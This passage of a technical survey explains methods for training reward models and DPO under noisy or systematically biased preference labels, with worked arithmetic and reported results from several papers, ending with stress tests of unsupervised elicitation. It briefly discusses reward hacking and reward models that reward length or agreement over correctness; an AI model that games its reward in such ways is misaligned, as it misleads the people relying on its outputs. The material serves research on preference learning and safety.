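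*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applied this correction to DPO. Random flips leave the right response ahead in every pair, so the correction mainly restores the size of its lead. In the earlier example, it would bring the lead from 1.05 back to 2.20. The correction doesn't recover the information lost to flips. By the paper's error bound, robust DPO still needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO on clean labels, the same factor as before.

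In one test of robust DPO, a GPT-2 model was trained to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped at random. A separate sentiment model scored the reviews from 0 to 1. Robust DPO reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while plain DPO on the partly flipped labels reached 0.88.

They also trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with its original labels, whose errors are natural and probably partly systematic. Robust DPO improved the win rate against the data set's chosen responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO. It's not clear that the gain came from undoing errors. The best assumed error rate in an earlier trial was ε = 0.1, although the audits described above contradicted 25–44% of this data set's labels. The correction also strengthens every update by adding ε/(1 − 2ε) to each pair's influence on training,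 so that influence no longer shrinks towards zero as the model comes to agree with the pair's label.

### One rate for every pair

The correction assumes that all pairs have the same flip rate. If a share q of the labels on some kind of pair favour a response, the corrected loss gives that response an effective weight of

(q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 10% of ordinary pairs and 70% of tempting pairs, in which the worse answer looks better. The average error rate was 22%. If a team measures that average accurately and sets ε = 0.22, the weight on the wrong answer in tempting pairs rises from 70% to (0.7 − 0.22)/0.56 = 86%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the wrong answer's lead more than doubles, from 0.85 to 1.79.

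On ordinary pairs the correction goes too far in the other direction. The right answer gets a weight of 121% and the wrong one −21%. With a negative weight, the model can keep lowering its loss by moving the two scores further apart, without limit. (Chowdhury and colleagues' proofs avoid this by assuming that scores are bounded.)

The formula does work if the team uses a separate error rate for each kind of pair. With ε = 0.7 on tempting pairs, the right answer's weight is (0.3 − 0.7)/(1 − 1.4), or exactly 100%. The theory normally excludes rates above one half, but the arithmetic fails only at exactly one half, where the labels carry no information. A rough estimate is enough to favor the right answer. The audit of 50 tempting pairs in the previous section put their error rate between 57% and 83%, which gives the right answer a weight between 193% and 80%. But the team first has to know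 that tempting pairs exist and check some of them against trusted labels.

### Label smoothing and adaptive margins

Label smoothing trains a model to give the recorded choice a probability of 1 − α instead of 1, to limit overconfidence. On average, this has the same effect as flipping a share α of the labels at random. If a share q of the labels favour a response, smoothing changes its average target probability from q to α + (1 − 2α)q. With α = 0.22, the target for the wrong answer in tempting pairs falls from 70% to 61%. Smoothing weakens a systematic error but can't reverse it, and it also weakens correct preferences.

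An adaptive margin works in the opposite direction, requiring the chosen response to lead by a set amount that is larger for pairs where the difference in quality seems clear. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) combines the two ideas using preference strength, the average lead that ten reward models trained on the same labels give the chosen response. The method converts this strength into a target probability with the function σ from the Bradley-Terry model.

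In one HH-RLHF pair, the user asks how to study efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", while the rejected one gives several strategies. The preference strength is −5.86, so the target for the chosen response is 0.3%, which effectively flips the label. The earlier pair about a running routine has a strength close to zero, so its target is almost exactly 50% and the model is trained to score the two responses equally. Wang and colleagues report that their method made reinforcement learning more stable and improved the final model.

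This form of confidence weighting assumes that when ten models contradict a label, the models are usually right, but on tempting pairs they would usually be wrong. If the ten models have learned how often annotators choose each answer, they give the wrong answer a lead of 0.85 in every tempting pair. The target for the wrong answer is then 70%, whatever the recorded label was. The table compares the weight each method puts on the right answer.

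| Method | Ordinary pairs | Tempting pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 90% | 30% |
| Corrected loss, one rate (ε = 0.22) | 121% | 14% |
| Label smoothing (α = 0.22) | 72% | 39% |
| Targets from models that learned the labels | 90% | 30% |
| Corrected loss, separate rates | 100% | 100% |

Smoothing and margins don't help reliably on natural labels either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared each with standard training on a broad collection of preference data. The table shows average scores on RewardBench.

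| Loss | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 pairs | Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.5 | 68.2 | 75.7 | 77.5 |
| Label smoothing | 61.1 | 70.6 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| Margin | 66.1 | 70.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |

Smoothing helped in three cases out of four and margins in two. No single change was larger than 3.4 points.

### Estimating an error rate for each pair

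Xu and colleagues built their flip formula, described earlier, into a version of DPO called FA-DPO. The loss is −ln((1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)), where ε is now estimated separately for each pair. A small model predicts ε from the lengths of the responses, how unlikely their text is under the language model, and the gap between their implicit rewards. A pair with ε = 0.5 has no influence on training, and when ε is above 0.5, training favours the rejected response.

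Since labels alone can't separate errors from preferences, the method assumes that those features predict where annotators err and that the language model's preferences are already mostly correct. The proof that the error estimates converge assumes that the model's preference probabilities are exactly right.

To test the method, Xu and colleagues generated a random rule based on the same kinds of features and flipped every pair that the rule gave at least an 80% probability of being flipped. The table shows accuracy on clean test labels when 40% of the training pairs were flipped this way. HH_Golden is a version of Anthropic's data in which chosen and rejected responses are easy to tell apart.

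| Model and data | DPO | Robust DPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, UltraFeedback | 51.9% | 47.7% | 70.8% |
| Pythia 1B, HH_Golden | 58.6% | 56.8% | 98.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, UltraFeedback | 65.0% | 64.0% | 78.9% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 63.1% | 78.5% |

Robust DPO, which assumes a single noise rate for all pairs, did worse than plain DPO in three of the four cases, as the calculation for tempting pairs suggests. At noise rates of 10–30%, however, it did better in all eight comparisons, often by less than a point. The stronger training signal from correctly labelled pairs may have outweighed the harm from mislabelled ones.

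FA-DPO's results are impressive, but the test favored it because the rule that created the errors had the same mathematical form as its estimator. Real annotators' errors may not follow that form. Xu and colleagues did restrict the estimator to length features, which gave it less information than the rule used. On UltraFeedback's original labels, FA-DPO raised Pythia's accuracy on held-out labels from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate against the starting model stayed at about 67%, so the responses were not noticeably better.

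The method also depends on what the language model learns first. Xu and colleagues normally begin with a warm-up, in which the error estimator learns from the language model's early judgements. With 20% of HH_Golden labels flipped, accuracy was 97–99% with the warm-up and 77–85% without it, compared with 83.5% for plain DPO. If those judgements are biased, the estimator will start from that bias. This is plausible, since the early reward models in *WorldPM* relied on length more than the human voters did.

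A bias toward long answers would be particularly hard for FA-DPO to detect. Its length features are the average length of the two responses and the absolute difference between them, so swapping the responses doesn't change either feature. The estimator can learn that annotators make more mistakes when lengths differ greatly, but not that the mistakes favour the longer response. A consistent bias toward length would look like a genuine preference. Adding a feature for which response is longer would let the estimator represent the bias, but distinguishing it from a genuine preference would still require trusted labels.

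### Similar answers and sparse factors

Pan and colleagues assume that responses with similar meanings deserve similar scores. Their reward model uses optimal transport, a method for pairing two collections with the least total mismatch, to match the recorded labels with the model's predicted scores. The mismatch between a label and a score is larger when they disagree or when their responses differ in meaning. The method matches only part of the data and ignores the examples with the largest mismatch. Pan and colleagues set the ignored share to the noise rate that Cleanlab estimates.

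The experiments flipped up to 20% of the labels in three data sets, with one fixed rate for positive labels and another for negative ones. The table shows the mean squared error at the 20% level, measured on unaltered test labels.

| Training | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Best of 15 other noise-robust methods | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
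| Optimal transport, without meaning | 0.065 | 0.109 | 0.062 |
| Optimal transport | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

The method keeps most of its gain when the matching cost leaves out meaning and uses only the disagreement between labels and scores. It then works much like a filter that discards labels the model rates as unlikely. The benefit also carried over to language model training, where a Qwen model's safety score on one collection of attacks rose from 0.658 to 0.684 after reinforcement learning with the new reward model.

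Pan and colleagues designed the method for errors that depend on the example, but the flips in this test depended only on the class. They acknowledge that the method may fail if the noise resembles the regular patterns of clean data. Tempting pairs would produce this kind of noise, because the responses most similar to a long wrong answer about Everest are other long wrong answers, most of which also carry favourable labels. The minority of correct labels would be the hardest to match, so the method would tend to ignore them.

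Duan and colleagues assume instead that genuine preferences depend on a few factors. Their model describes each response by non-negative factors and computes the reward as a weighted sum of them, using the same weights across the whole data set. A Bayesian prior pulls most factors and weights towards zero, which should remove features that only happen to accompany good answers.

On the RewardBench comparison above, this model scored 2.0 to 8.0 points higher than standard training and beat smoothing and margins every time. When Duan and colleagues added label noise at rates of 10–40%, its advantage grew to as much as 16.7 points. A strong 8-billion-parameter reward model with cleaner data gained much less, rising from 93.1 to 93.6.

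They also measured length bias directly, using the hard condition of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.488 with standard training to 0.123 with the new model. This is the best evidence that a change to the model can reduce a systematic bias without anyone labelling the bias. But the new model still got most of these questions wrong. Its reported scores imply an accuracy of about 36%, compared with 33.6% for standard training, and both are well below guessing. Sparsity also doesn't distinguish a bias from a preference in principle, because "longer is better" is a single factor, and a sparse model is likely to keep it if it predicts many labels.

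### Better losses or better data?

Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork-Reward-V2, compared several reward models derived from the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2. Their earlier reward model had the highest average over seven benchmarks, at 71.2. Every variant with a modified loss scored lower, though one averaged 71.0 and beat the original on three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues limit the conclusion to this family of models. The modified losses had various aims, so the comparison doesn't directly test resistance to label errors.

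Their new 0.6-billion-parameter model, trained with the standard Bradley-Terry loss on data they had cleaned with human guidance, averaged 70.9. It nearly matched a model 45 times as large, which suggests that the cleaning helped more than any of these losses, although the models differ in more than their data.

### Weighting a source whose bias is known

Developers can also keep the standard loss and give less weight to data they trust less. The previous section did this for 100 expert ratings and an unlimited number of crowdworker ratings that run 0.2 too high. With 900 crowdworker ratings, giving their average a weight of W produces a mean squared error of

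0.01(1 − W)² + (1/900 + 0.04)W².

The lowest error is 0.0080, at W = 0.196, compared with 0.0334 for plain pooling. At this weight, one crowdworker rating counts about 1/37 as much as one expert rating.

If the team is unsure of the bias, overestimating it is safer than underestimating it. If the team believes the bias is 0.1, it will set W to 0.47, and the error will be 0.0120, which is worse than ignoring the crowdworkers (0.0100). If it believes the bias is 0.4, it will set W to 0.06, and the error will be 0.0090, which is still a small improvement.

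Weighting each source by its statistical precision would badly mislead the team. The average of the 900 crowdworker ratings has a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for the average of the 100 expert ratings, so the crowdworkers would get 90% of the weight, the same as with plain pooling. More crowdworker ratings would raise that share.

### Trusting the model over its labels

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) took model confidence further by letting a large model overrule the small model that labelled its data. The training loss mixes two terms,

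(1 − α) × loss on the small model's label + α × loss on the large model's own answer,

where the "own answer" is the large model's current prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. The added term rewards the large model for confidently disagreeing with a label. With labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, this brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The researchers reported that it didn't yet work on ChatGPT preference data.

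On tempting pairs, where 30% of labels are right, the result depends on which answer the large model initially prefers. If it prefers the right answer, that answer's weight is 0.3(1 − α) + α, which exceeds one half when α is above 0.29. If it prefers the wrong answer, the right answer's weight falls to 0.3(1 − α), so the added term makes the bias worse.

Later work has tried to do without annotators' labels on the hard task. *Unsupervised elicitation* searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from one another. *Easy-to-hard generalization* trains a model on easy examples with reliable labels, in the hope that it will apply the same concept to harder ones. Neither method can copy annotators' errors on the hard task.

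These methods can instead find the wrong concept. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to be impossible, in which the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun. The model isn't told about this preference, and the method did no better than guessing. Preference data partly share this problem, because a developer may want short answers or a particular safety policy, which a model can't infer from its own concept of quality.

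### Anthropic's stress tests

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods of this kind under more realistic conditions. Most of the methods train a probe on pairs of prompts that end in "Yes" and "No" to find a direction in the activations that consistently separates the two. Others use prompts whose example answers come from the model itself. None of the methods performed reliably on all three challenges.

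In one set of tests, the data contained a feature more salient to the model than truth. The model had to identify the correct solution to a maths problem, while the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than five points when the feature was extra punctuation, and less than two when it was a change of tense, presumably because those features are less salient to the model.

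The prompt asked whether each of a set of political statements was factually correct. All the methods except one kind of ensemble gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Political leaning was unrelated to the truth, but in preference data with a systematic error, the labels would favour agreement or length, so they would match the mistakes of a model that relied on the same feature.

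Unbalanced data were another problem. The researchers trained the methods on sequences of computer commands, of which 99% or 100% were safe, and tested whether they could pick out malicious ones. Only the easy-to-hard probe had an AUROC above 0.75. Trained on simple statements about which of two numbers is larger, it reached 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. In a March 2026 summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues add that the unsupervised methods did poorly even on balanced data, partly because they picked up features such as length.

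The last challenge mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, to test whether methods would be confident only about the maths. Some methods ranked the maths solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8. But for every method, the maths accounted for less than 60% of the variation in scores, where 50% would mean equal confidence about maths and politics. One prompting method classified all the liberal answers as correct. Weighting examples by this kind of confidence would give political opinions about as much influence as maths solutions.

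The researchers tried to improve results by combining several probes, or by adding easy labelled examples to an unsupervised method. Both helped in some tests but not consistently. They didn't test the confidence loss from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, though they describe such losses as similar to the methods they studied. Some of the data were artificial, particularly the mixture of maths and politics.

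Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices. Developers would use these methods where they have no trusted labels, so they would have nothing to check the results against. The researchers could measure the failures only because they had the correct answers to their test sets.
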